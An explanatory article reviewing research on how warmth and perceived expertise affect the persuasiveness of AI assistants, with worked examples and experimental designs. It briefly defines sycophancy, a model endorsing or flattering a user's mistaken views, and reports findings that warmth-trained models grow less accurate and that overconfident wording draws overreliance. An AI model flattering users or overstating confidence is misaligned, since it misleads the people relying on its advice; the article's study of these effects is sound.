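# Do Warmth and Perceived Expertise Together Make AI More Persuasive?

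## Warmth, expertise and persuasion: the terms and the question

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or favours, caused by a message or conversation. The change depends partly on what the message contains and partly on who delivers it. People tend to be persuaded more by speakers they like and by speakers who seem to know the subject. Psychologists established both tendencies with human speakers, and both are now relevant to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions and give advice in conversation. A developer can make an assistant chatty or dry, and can choose whether to introduce it as a specialist, without changing the facts in its answers.

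Warmth is how friendly and well-meaning a speaker seems. Perceived expertise is how much a speaker seems to know about the subject, whether or not the speaker actually knows it. A warm assistant can still tell a user, kindly, that he is wrong. Warmth is therefore different from sycophancy, which is what researchers call it when a model endorses or flatters whatever the user already thinks, even when the user is mistaken.

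Developers can make an assistant friendlier by giving it written instructions about tone before the conversation starts (prompting) or by training it further on examples of warm replies (fine-tuning). Prompted warmth can be very simple. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) produced it with one of three stock greetings that praised the user's question, an emoji after the opening answer and another after the last bullet point. Such choices matter more now because, as Yazan and colleagues describe, people increasingly use assistants for advice on decisions as well as to look things up.

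### Persuasion, trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how strongly they agree with a claim, often on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they hear a message. The difference between the two ratings is the belief change, which is easy to confuse with trust and reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. You rely on an assistant when you act on its advice, whether or not you say you trust it.

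Suppose a man's washing machine breaks and he asks an AI assistant whether to repair it or buy a new one. Before the conversation, he rates his agreement with "repair is the better buy" at 40 out of 100. The assistant's reply favours repair, and afterwards he rates his agreement at 65, so the conversation has persuaded him by 25 points. He may still not trust the assistant much, because it gave him a wrong train time last month, and he may buy a new machine anyway, because no repairer can come for a fortnight. In that case he has been persuaded with little trust and no reliance. He could also rely on the assistant without being persuaded, if he books a repairer while still at 40 because the assistant has already found the phone number and he is tired of thinking about the decision.

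Lee and See explain such gaps with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A shortage of time, a heavy workload or confidence in one's own judgement can each prevent trust from leading to reliance.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments meant to measure trust in AI. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and "trust" meant the percentage of cases in which they followed the machine's prediction, which is a measure of reliance. In the other, people looked at an algorithm's university admissions decisions and filled in a questionnaire, which measured their attitude. The two sets of results might therefore differ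 without contradicting each other. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists several more AI studies in which questionnaire answers did not match behaviour.

Weight of advice is a common measure of how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A person who guesses that a used car is worth $4,000, hears $6,000 from an assistant and settles on $5,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Scharowski and colleagues class this as reliance, but a price estimate is also a belief, so one could just as well call the shift persuasion.

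An experiment by Yazan and colleagues with a current assistant shows the split between persuasion, measured as shifts in confidence, and reliance, measured as changed decisions. The 407 participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a new flood barrier, and an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget, chatted with an assistant instructed to present counterarguments to the experts, and then decided again. With every version of the assistant, most of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. A warm tone and explanations built around the user's own job or hobbies each changed how far people's confidence moved, but neither had a detectable effect on their decisions. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on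 it more.

Neither a questionnaire about trust nor a count of how many people took a friendly assistant's advice can establish whether the assistant changes what people believe.

### Credibility, warmth and competence

An older term for what the speaker contributes to persuasion is source credibility, which means how believable the speaker is. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, who ran experiments on opinion change from the 1940s onwards, divided it into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is being in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness is being likely to tell it. A speaker can have either without the other. A dishonest mechanic, for example, has expertise but isn't trustworthy.

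Several recent studies of AI assistants start instead from the stereotype content model, a theory of how people form impressions of individuals and groups. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argue that people who meet a stranger must judge whether the stranger means well and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions. The first judgment is about warmth, or perceived intent, which includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. The second is about competence, or perceived ability, which includes intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy. All four combinations of high and low warmth and competence occur. For example, American respondents tend to see older people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but not warm.

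When people judge a single individual, however, the two ratings tend to rise together, though only modestly. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It complicates experiments because a change meant only to make an assistant friendlier may also make it seem more capable.

Competence is also broader than perceived expertise. An assistant can seem quick, fluent and generally capable without appearing to know anything about washing machines. Many studies measure competence rather than expertise, so their results apply only roughly to expertise.

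*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* applies warmth and competence to software fairly directly. Competence becomes whether the system meets its users' functional needs, and warmth becomes whether it shows good intentions towards them. Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but cannot properly trust it, because a machine cannot betray anyone. Scharowski and colleagues report the reply that talk of trust is appropriate where people attribute intent to the system. People do seem to attribute something of the kind. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 58 people, most of them young adults, talk with a chatbot whose prompts set warmth and competence at minimal, medium or maximal. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point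 scale, while competence had no significant effect on them. Attributing human qualities to a machine is called anthropomorphism. Competence had the larger effect on ratings of trust, raising them by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth.

Warmth is the harder of the two dimensions to define, because it covers both being nice and being honest. In *You want to give a good impression?*, Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2012) studied niceness and honesty separately. They told 105 Italian students about an invented ethnic group, the Ortandesi, who were about to immigrate to Italy. Each student read that the group was high or low on one set of traits: sociability (friendly, warm, likeable), morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) or competence (intelligent, competent, skilful). The students then rated their overall impression of the group from 1 to 7.

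| Traits described | High | Low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 5.58 | 1.94 | 3.64 |
| Sociability | 4.88 | 3.56 | 1.32 |
| Competence | 4.73 | 3.30 | 1.43 |

Honesty made nearly three times as much difference as friendliness to people's impressions of an imaginary group. The ratio should not be applied to assistants, because it doesn't measure whether people changed their beliefs about anything the group said, but the distinction between honesty and friendliness should be. *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart* (Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, 2016) found that how much people value someone's sociability and competence depends on whether they think that person is moral. The paper's explanation is that people use morality to judge what someone intends, and sociability and competence to judge how likely that person is to succeed, so an immoral person is worse if they are also charming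 and clever.

An assistant's friendly greeting can therefore work in two ways. The user may take it as a sign of good intent, which is relevant to trustworthiness and so to whether the answer deserves belief, or may simply like the assistant more, which has no bearing on whether the answer is true. Greetings and emojis seem to show sociability and are very weak evidence of honesty. Fiske and colleagues give a reason to expect people to discount them. Observers treat nice behaviour as weak evidence of character, since anyone can be nice when it benefits them, but treat a single nasty act as revealing.

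How much warmth and perceived expertise matter depends on how hard the listener is thinking. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed this idea in the 1980s as the elaboration likelihood model, using "elaboration" to mean thinking a message through. Listeners who have both the motive and the ability to think take the central route. They weigh the arguments, and if they change their minds, the change tends to last. Listeners who are bored, distracted or unable to follow the argument take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's niceness, a professor's title or the length of the answer. Most listening falls between these extremes, and the effect of a cue can vary with the listener's attention. Someone barely paying attention agrees because the speaker is a professor, someone paying moderate attention may read more carefully for the same reason, and someone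 paying close attention treats the title as one piece of evidence among others. If the model is right, a warm tone should be more persuasive to a user idly asking which phone to buy than to one checking each step of the argument.

### What it means for two effects to interact

Two features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The simplest way to look for this is a 2×2 experiment: four versions of an assistant, with each feature either present or absent, and a different group of people talking to each. Suppose the average belief change, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, comes out like this:

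| | Does not seem expert | Seems expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral tone** | 6 | 9 |
| **Warm tone** | 8 | ? |

Warmth alone adds 2 points to the baseline of 6, and expertise alone adds 3. If the effects simply add, the assistant with both features should move people by 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 points. If it moves them by 14, the features strengthen each other, and the interaction is +3. If it moves them by 9, they partly cancel, and the interaction is −2. In general:

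interaction = both − warm only − expert only + neither

We can also read the same sum as a comparison of what warmth does in each column. With a result of 14, warmth adds 2 points when the assistant does not seem expert and 5 points when it does. With a result of 9, warmth still adds 2 points when the assistant does not seem expert, but adds nothing when it does.

Warmth and perceived expertise may interact positively. In Solomon Asch's 1946 work on impressions of people, an intelligent person seemed wise if also warm, but sly if cold. If a warm tone makes users think an assistant is honest, it should add more to persuasion when the assistant also seems knowledgeable, because honesty is not much use in an ignorant source. If the tone only makes the assistant likeable, that reasoning doesn't apply.

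The bottom-right cell can be the largest without an interaction: at 11, it would still be the largest of the four, but the interaction would be zero. A positive interaction also doesn't guarantee that the assistant with both features is the most persuasive. In the Harborview experiment, warmth alone and personal tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive. Combining them recovered the loss, which is a positive interaction, but the combination was still no more persuasive than the plain, neutral assistant. The experiment tested tailoring rather than expertise, so it doesn't show what warmth and expertise do together.

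### Two separate questions

Comparing the four cells shows whether warmth and expertise interact. Judging whether friendliness changes beliefs more than it should also requires knowing how often the assistant is right. Justified belief change is how far a reasonable listener would change their belief, given the assistant's accuracy. Excess belief change is the observed change minus the justified change.

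In the additive case, the four assistants change beliefs by 6, 8, 9 and 11 points. Suppose they all give the same arguments and are equally accurate, and that their accuracy justifies a change of 6 points. The 8-point change produced by the warm, non-expert assistant is then 2 points too large, even though the interaction is zero. If the assistant with both features instead changes beliefs by 14 points, the features reinforce each other, but people still believe it slightly too little if it is reliable enough to justify 15. Perceived expertise complicates the comparison because a larger change is justified if the assistant really is better on the subject, but not if "specialist" is only a label.

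Lee and See make a similar comparison for trust. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what a machine can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. In one of their cases, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Earlier work cited by Yazan and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, so that it warrants less trust. Where that happens, the warmer version of a conversational assistant ought to persuade people less than the plain one.

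## Predicting the result from research on human speakers

Psychologists have varied the friendliness and credentials of human speakers in experiments since the mid-twentieth century. Anyone planning to test an AI assistant can use these experiments to predict the result, but the findings support more than one prediction.

In the earlier example, a neutral assistant that does not seem expert changes beliefs by 6 points. Warmth alone raises this to 8, and perceived expertise alone raises it to 9. The disagreement is about how much an assistant with both changes beliefs.

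### The rival predictions

The simplest prediction is that the effects add, giving 11 points. Listeners would then be treating friendliness and expertise as separate strengths of the speaker. Many persuasion theorists have assumed something close to this. Linne, Schäfer and Bohner (2022) note in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* that these theorists treat a speaker's qualities as interchangeable, so that it matters whether a quality is good or bad but not which quality it is.

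Another possibility is that the features strengthen each other and the total exceeds 11. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) compare a source's expertise to the slope of a regression line and its bias to the intercept. Expertise affects how far a listener moves for each extra dollar the source reports, and bias affects how much the listener first knocks off the report. One simple way to write this is:

change in belief = weight given to the source × (report − suspected bias − own estimate)

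Suppose you think a used car is worth $4,000 and someone tells you it is worth $6,000. You suspect this person of inflating prices by $1,000, so you treat their estimate as $5,000. You then raise your own estimate a fifth of the way towards that figure if the person is a novice, and three fifths if the person is an expert.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| **You suspect $1,000 of inflation** | $200 | $600 |
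| **You suspect none** | $400 | $1,200 |

Removing the suspicion adds $200 to the novice's influence and $600 to the expert's, an interaction of +$400. So if a warm tone makes people suspect less bias, it should increase the influence of an assistant more when the assistant seems expert. But a warm tone could also increase suspicion, as a very friendly car salesman may do with a buyer.

The features could also partly cancel each other, giving a total below 11. A listener who already agrees because the speaker is a professor may have little need for a second reason. Or, as Linne and colleagues suggest, one quality may distract a listener who is looking for the other, so that a speaker with both persuades less than a speaker with only the quality that matters at the time.

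Finally, the answer may depend on what the listener wants. According to the motive-matching hypothesis, people who want to be right pay attention to competence, and people who want to get along with others pay attention to warmth. If so, adding warmth to an AI that seems expert would make it much more persuasive to some users and barely more persuasive to others. Linne and colleagues cite some indirect support from Dubois and others, who found that powerful audiences responded more to arguments about competence, and less powerful audiences more to arguments about warmth.

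### Experiments that varied one quality at a time

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) is the classic demonstration that the source of a message matters. Hovland and Weiss gave Yale history students short articles on four controversies of the time and varied the source named at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. In an earlier survey, about 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

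The main analysis covers 61 students, who each read four articles. After subtracting the cases where opinions moved away from the article's position, opinions moved towards it in 23.0% of cases when the named source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. The students learned about as much from both, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% on a factual quiz, so the source mainly affected whether they accepted the material. The effect varied by topic. For submarines, the net change was 36.0% with a credible source and zero with a less credible one, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

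Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the others had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggest that this "sleeper effect" occurs because people stop connecting what they read with who wrote it. A test that measures beliefs only at the end of a conversation could therefore overstate a persona's long-term effect.

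This experiment can't separate the effects of knowledge and honesty, because Oppenheimer had a reputation for both. It also compares sources that people trusted with sources that they actively distrusted. Hovland and Weiss attribute most of the difference to readers rejecting the distrusted source, but note that they had no neutral source for comparison. People don't distrust a plain-toned assistant the way those readers distrusted *Pravda*, so making it warmer should have a much smaller effect than replacing *Pravda* with Oppenheimer.

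The same caution applies to likeability. Chaiken (1980, *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*) had students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates as mature or complained that they were immature. He then argued for an unpopular position, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss his topic later, which gave them a reason to think about it. Those who didn't expect a discussion moved 2.59 points on a 15-point scale when the administrator was likeable and 1.18 when he was unlikeable. Those who expected one moved 2.48 and 1.88 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

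The evidence that likeability matters only to people who don't much care about the topic is weaker than it looks from those four averages. Chaiken tested directly whether likeability mattered more to one group than to the other and got p = .25, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if involvement made no difference.

Her second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, gave clearer support. It compared one argument from a likeable administrator with five from a rude one. When students were told that the trimester system might start in 1985, probably after they had left, they moved 4.68 points after the likeable man's one argument and only 2.18 after the rude man's five. When they were told it might start in 1981, they moved more for the rude man (3.73 points against 2.78), although that difference was not significant on its own.

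A less famous result from the first experiment matters more for combining warmth with expertise. The students also rated the likeable administrator as more expert, more trustworthy and less biased, although both versions made the same case about sleep or term dates. Students who thought him more expert changed their opinions more, with correlations of .29 and .25 in the two groups. Ratings of his attractiveness, which included warmth and friendliness, showed no such link. So being likeable may have made him more persuasive partly by making him seem more expert. If that also happens with assistants, warmth should add less when a credential already makes the assistant seem expert, which is a reason to expect partial cancelling.

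The standard experiment on expertise itself is by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording that argued for a compulsory exam before graduation. The recording was supposedly based on a report by either a local high school class or a national commission under a Princeton professor. Its arguments were either strong, with statistics, or weak, with anecdotes. Half of the students believed the exam might start the following year, and the rest believed it would not start for ten years. The scores below are standardised, so one unit is roughly one standard deviation of the students' attitudes.

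| | Expert source | Non-expert source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Next year, strong arguments** | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| **Next year, weak arguments** | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| **In ten years, strong arguments** | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| **In ten years, weak arguments** | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.89 |

On average, the expert label made the message about 0.7 units more persuasive to students whom the exam would never affect, but only about 0.1 units more persuasive to those who might have to sit it, who responded to the quality of the arguments instead. Petty and colleagues explain that this design also improves on Chaiken's, because a student can notice that a speaker has six arguments without thinking about any of them, whereas telling good arguments from bad ones takes some thought. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the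 same pattern when sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed a product.

The Missouri students rated how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale. They gave the commission 6.8 and the high school class 5.7, but they gave speakers with strong arguments 7.6 and those with weak arguments 4.9. The quality of the arguments therefore affected the ratings more than twice as much as the speaker's label did. An assistant that answers well may look expert however it is introduced, and a title may not add much authority to one that answers badly.

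Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research in 2004 and concluded that highly credible sources generally persuade more than others, but that the effect depends on the message, the listener and the setting, and that high credibility can sometimes reduce persuasion. In a later meta-analysis, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel tested whether the effect of credibility depends on people's motive and ability to think about the message. They found that it did only when people had no existing attitude to the topic and couldn't form one from the message, and even then the effect faded quickly. On this evidence, an AI's persona should matter most when a user asks about an unfamiliar topic and the answer contains too little information to judge.

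### Experiments that combined the two qualities

Warmth and expertise can each persuade, then, mostly when people are not thinking hard. None of these experiments crosses the two.

Some of the studies that do combine two qualities look at trustworthiness, which overlaps with warmth but isn't the same as friendliness. *Better Liked than Right* (McGinnies and Ward, 1980) varied both trustworthiness and expertise. The source with both qualities persuaded people most, and a trustworthy source was more persuasive than an untrustworthy one whether or not it was expert. In a small experiment reported in *Communicator credibility* (Lui and Standing, 1989), 36 nuns listened to the same message about AIDS from a supposed priest, a supposed doctor or a neutral source. They found the priest more believable than the doctor, but nuns have more reason than most people to believe a priest, and the experiment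 measured believability rather than changes in opinion. We can't infer much from either result about emojis and compliments, which make an assistant seem nice without showing that it is honest.

Linne and colleagues made the most direct comparison of warmth with competence in persuasion, using social groups with different stereotypes as sources. In their first study, 92 people, nearly all of them university students, read an online review of a shower foam that supposedly summarised the comments of 153 members of one group. Lawyers and career women represented the stereotype of being competent but cold, and housewives and disabled people the stereotype of being warm but less competent. The researchers chose students as a group that participants would see as both warm and competent. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to buy the foam and to recommend it.

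| Source of the review | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Competent but cold | 3.49 |
| Warm but less competent | 2.45 |
| Both (students) | 3.40 |

The gap of about one point between the competent and the warm groups was statistically significant (p = .003). Students did only as well as lawyers and career women, although participants saw students as much warmer. Across the whole sample, people who rated their source as more competent liked the foam slightly more, and people who rated their source as warmer liked the foam slightly less.

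The participants had also read the review with some care. They rated features of the foam supported by strong arguments at 6.27 and those supported by weak arguments at 3.96, and the source had no detectable effect on this gap. Linne and colleagues infer that people's attitudes depended directly on competence as well as on their judgment of the arguments. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people stop using such cues once they think about the content.

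Competence here was separate from knowledge of the product. In a pilot study, people thought housewives knew the most about shower foam, yet housewives were in the less persuasive group. Seeming generally capable apparently persuaded people more than relevant knowledge did, so a result about competence may not predict well what happens when an assistant claims to be a specialist.

Linne and colleagues conclude that the effects of warmth and competence do not add. The data can't show this, because the study had no group that was both cold and incompetent, which is needed to calculate the interaction. Suppose such a group had scored 2.54. Simple addition would then predict 3.49 + 2.45 − 2.54 = 3.40 for the group with both qualities, which matches that group's actual score. The effects would then add, with warmth having an effect of about zero. A lower score for the missing group would mean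 that the two qualities partly cancelled, and a higher one that they strengthened each other. It is safer to conclude that warmth gave no visible help to a source that already seemed competent.

Warmth may have failed because the participants, who were strangers to the source and were filling in an evaluation form, cared mainly about giving a sensible answer. The second study tested this with 203 people in a laboratory. Before reading the review, they spent a minute imagining a game in which players cross a net of ropes strung between trees. The researchers asked some to imagine taking great care not to touch the ropes, which was meant to prompt a motive to be accurate. They asked the others to imagine holding hands with fellow players and not minding the ropes, which was meant to prompt a motive to connect.

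This time neither kind of source was more persuasive overall. The competent groups were more persuasive after the careful version of the game, and the warm groups were more persuasive after the cooperative version, as the motive-matching hypothesis predicts. The interaction between source and motive was barely significant (p = .046) and accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in attitudes. Students, the group with both qualities, were not significantly more persuasive even than the groups whose strength didn't match the motive.

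Three other findings weaken this result. The interaction is no longer significant when the analysis includes the student source (p = .10), although it becomes significant again (p = .034) after adjusting for how favourable people's thoughts about the foam were. Participants' own ratings of their source's warmth and competence did not interact significantly with motive in the full model. And when people rated individual features of the foam, the warm groups gave higher ratings than the competent ones across both motives (5.59 versus 5.11), which reverses the first study's result and isn't what motive matching predicts.

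The first study was also small. Linne and colleagues calculate that it had only a 66% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Stereotypes also introduce other influences, since a reader who hears that 153 lawyers liked a shower foam may think about income or the oddity of the survey as well as competence. The students were the only source group that participants belonged to themselves, and participants rated them somewhat less competent than the lawyers and career women. Liking a shower foam is also quite different from believing a factual claim.

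Linne and colleagues describe research by Ziegler and others suggesting that a surprising combination of traits, such as a likeable layperson or a dislikeable expert, can make people read the message more closely. Closer reading would help a speaker with good arguments and hurt one with bad arguments. The size of the interaction between warmth and expertise could therefore depend on how good the AI's answers are, even if the personas stay the same.

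Marketing researchers have made a bolder claim, that warmth and competence together give an extra boost. Aaker, Garbinsky and Vohs (2012), in *Cultivating admiration in brands*, call the combination the "golden quadrant". They asked 408 adults to rate the warmth and competence of one of eight brands, which included McDonald's, Shell and Tylenol, and to say how likely they would be to buy it if they needed such a product in the next 30 days.

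People were more willing to buy brands that seemed competent (p = .002). Warmth on its own had no significant effect (p = .51). The interaction between warmth and competence was positive but fell short of the usual standard for significance (p = .09). Aaker and colleagues call it marginal in their results but treat it as established in their discussion.

Their explanation for the boost is that people admire brands with both qualities and buy what they admire. But warmth and competence showed no sign of interacting in their effect on admiration (p = .51), so the study supports the explanation even less than it supports the boost. The study also measured people's impressions of the brands instead of manipulating them. Someone who buys Tropicana every week may describe it as warm and competent because he already likes it. The study is weak evidence for strengthening, and it measured intention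 to buy, which can rise without any change in what people believe.

The experiment closest to the full 2×2 design measured a medical outcome. In *Harnessing the placebo effect*, Howe, Goyer and Crum (2017) pricked participants' skin with histamine to produce a small allergic reaction. A doctor then applied a cream with no active ingredients. According to the review *Placebo and the law of identification*, the doctor told some participants the cream would stop the reaction and reduce the itching, and told others it would make the reaction worse.

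In *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019), a study with 164 participants, the doctor also played one of four roles. In the warm roles the doctor gave a name and used the patient's name, and in the cold roles the doctor did neither. In the competent roles the doctor spoke fluently in a clear, confident tone, and in the less competent roles the doctor sounded unsure and used filler words. These are fairly small changes of manner that a developer could write into an assistant's instructions.

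Jarrett (2017) reports in *The placebo effect is amplified when doctors appear likeable and competent* that what a doctor said about a cream influenced the size of a skin reaction, most strongly when the doctor seemed both likeable and competent. The effect disappeared when the doctor was colder and less competent.

That supports combining warmth and competence, but it doesn't show that they strengthen each other. If each added a fixed amount to the doctor's influence, the doctor with both would still do best and the doctor with neither would still do worst. The answer depends on the results for the two mixed roles. If a warm but fumbling doctor and a cold but fluent one each had half the influence of the doctor with both, the effects would simply add. The two qualities would strengthen each other only if the mixed doctors' combined influence were less than that of the doctor with both.

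Other medical experiments are even less useful for answering the question because they change several things at once. Howe and colleagues describe a trial by Rakel and others in which patients with colds had either a standard doctor's visit or an enhanced one, with more eye contact and empathy but also more information about the illness. The enhanced visit made the colds shorter and milder, but it's unclear which part helped.

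### Why the results differ

The studies disagree mainly about warmth. Competence helped in both the first shower foam study and the brand survey. Warmth had no effect on its own in the survey and, if anything, was slightly harmful in the foam study. But with the doctors, warmth appears to have been part of why the suggestion worked, and the nuns preferred a priest to a doctor.

This is partly because the studies measured different outcomes. An opinion about submarines is a belief, unlike a skin reaction or an intention to buy juice. A warm doctor might calm a patient, and that calm might affect the skin, without making the patient believe the claim about the cream more firmly. The brand and foam studies asked what people would buy or recommend, which depends on taste and price as well as belief.

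How much the listener depends on the speaker's good intentions probably matters more. If a lawyer recommends a shower foam, it makes little difference whether she cares about you. But a patient with a swelling arm depends on the doctor's goodwill as well as her skill, and Howe and colleagues argue that neither is much use to the patient without the other. The used car example is similar, because trust multiplies the value of expertise there too. This is a reason to expect warmth to strengthen the effect of expertise when people are vulnerable to the adviser, and to expect the two effects simply to add, or warmth to have no effect, when they are not.

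High stakes can also make people pay less attention to the speaker, however. Petty and colleagues found that students who might have to sit the exam largely ignored the speaker's credentials and judged the arguments. The two findings are compatible if the patients had no argument to judge. The doctor simply made a claim about a cream, with no statistics to support it, so they could judge only the doctor. High stakes should therefore make people examine the argument if there is one they can follow, and otherwise the speaker.

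Motive may explain the rest, and it would be the simplest explanation because it could account for both the foam reviews and the doctors. But the only experiment here that manipulated motive directly used an imaginary rope game, and the interaction it found appears in some analyses but not others. Motive matching is worth testing on assistants, but the evidence is too weak to assume it.

### Factual questions and personal advice

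Suppose a user asks an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. She wants the right answer, and doesn't much mind whether the assistant seems to care about her. Judging from the research on people, perceived expertise should change her belief more than warmth does, and the interaction between the two should be close to zero. In the running example, the four cells would look more like 6, 6, 9 and 9 than like 6, 8, 9 and 14. If warmth does add something, it will probably do so by making the assistant seem more knowledgeable, in which case it should add least when the assistant already has a credential. Both effects should be largest when she is idly curious and gets a bare answer, and smallest when the answer matters to her and comes with reasons she can check.

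Suppose another user asks whether to tell a friend that her partner has been lying to her. He can't look up the answer, he may want support as much as a conclusion, and bad advice could end the friendship. Warmth should matter more here than it does for the rice, and strengthening is more plausible, as long as he takes the friendly tone as a sign of good intent. This prediction is less certain because it relies on the rope game and the placebo cream. He also has good reason to think hard about the arguments, which should weaken the effect of any persona.

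The topic of a question is only a rough guide to what the user wants. Two people may ask the same question about a rash, one wanting a diagnosis and the other reassurance. If motive matching is right, a warm tone should persuade the person who wants reassurance more than the person who wants a diagnosis, even when the assistant gives both the same answer.

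## Making an assistant seem warm, expert or both

Testing these predictions requires four versions of one assistant: a plain one, a warm one, one that seems expert, and one that is warm and seems expert. All four have to give the same answers and the same reasons for them. If the warm version also explains things better, a difference in belief change could come from the explanation instead of the warmth.

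### Building the four versions

The safest method is to write the answer first and add the personality around it. For the man with the broken washing machine, the answer might be to repair it, because a new pump costs $150 fitted and the machine should last another four years. Half of the participants read this after "I'm happy to help you with this!" and half after "Here is an answer to your question", which is the same length. Within each half, the chat window is headed "Appliance repair specialist" for some participants and "Assistant" for the others.

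The label should go in the chat window, where only the user sees it. If the researcher also puts it in the model's instructions, the model may write a different answer.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a similar method for factual questions. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a neutral answer and then had a warm version of the chatbot rewrite it. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. But participants could also send their own messages, and the model wrote those replies on the spot, so the rest of the conversation could vary even though the first answer was fixed.

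### Ways to add warmth

Greetings are the simplest option because they don't change the answer. But some also hint at ability, such as "I can assist you with that," which is friendly but also a claim to be able to help.

Praise and emojis are riskier. The warm assistant in the Harborview flood-barrier experiment used both, and it was less persuasive than the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise may have made the assistant seem to be trying to persuade people. They also cite earlier research in which emoticons in formal settings made the sender seem less competent but no warmer. They tested neither explanation. Still, a researcher who relies on emojis to convey warmth could wrongly conclude that warmth doesn't persuade, when the problem was that emojis seemed out of place in a discussion of a flood-risk budget.

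Empathy can mean understanding someone's point of view (cognitive empathy), as in "I can see why the two quotes are confusing", or sharing their feelings (affective empathy), as in "How miserable, I'm so sorry". Cognitive empathy shows that the assistant has followed the problem, so it may also make the assistant seem more capable.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had GPT-4o rewrite a set of replies to sound like someone's closest and most supportive friend while keeping the facts, and checked a sample by hand. But a model trained on such replies may write new answers that are less accurate than those it wrote before. Fine-tuning is therefore useful for studying what happens when a company makes its assistant friendlier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth well.

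### Ways to add apparent expertise

A label such as "specialist" does not change the assistant's answers, but people may not notice or believe it. If the label is false, the researcher also has to tell participants so afterwards.

Technical vocabulary can make an assistant sound knowledgeable, but it also makes the answer harder to follow. If people then change their beliefs less, it could be because they didn't understand the argument. Jargon may also make the assistant seem colder.

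Confident wording has a strong effect, but it is also part of the message. "I'm certain it's the pump" indicates that the answer is more likely to be right than "I think it's the pump" does, so a sensible listener should weigh the two sentences differently whatever they think of the speaker. A neutral version is also hard to write. The review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that people take plain statements with no "I think" or "probably" as confident.

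Better answers can make an assistant seem more expert, as strong arguments did for the speaker in the Missouri exam experiment. But they also give people a good reason to believe the assistant, so a test of *perceived* expertise has to keep the quality of the answers constant.

Seeming expert is easy to confuse with being accurate because the same features can suggest both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made people rely less on the wrong ones.

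Confident wording has the same weakness as explanations. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's confidently worded answers to exam questions were wrong 11% to 16% of the time, depending on the language. People relied on confident wording 55% to 79% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each language gives a 7% to 12% chance that a confident answer is wrong and someone relies on it.

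A researcher should therefore measure both how expert people think each version is and how often its answers match an answer key. If accuracy differs between versions, the experiment no longer tests only the effect of people's impressions.

### When one cue changes both impressions

The most common failure is spillover, where a cue meant to change one impression also changes the other. Kadambi and colleagues measured this in their experiment on warmth and competence, and in a parallel experiment where 57 other people used chatbots that varied in the two kinds of empathy. The table shows how much people's ratings changed, on a seven-point scale, when the instruction went from minimal to maximal.

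| Instruction | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 |
| Affective empathy | +1.31 | −0.25 (not significant) |
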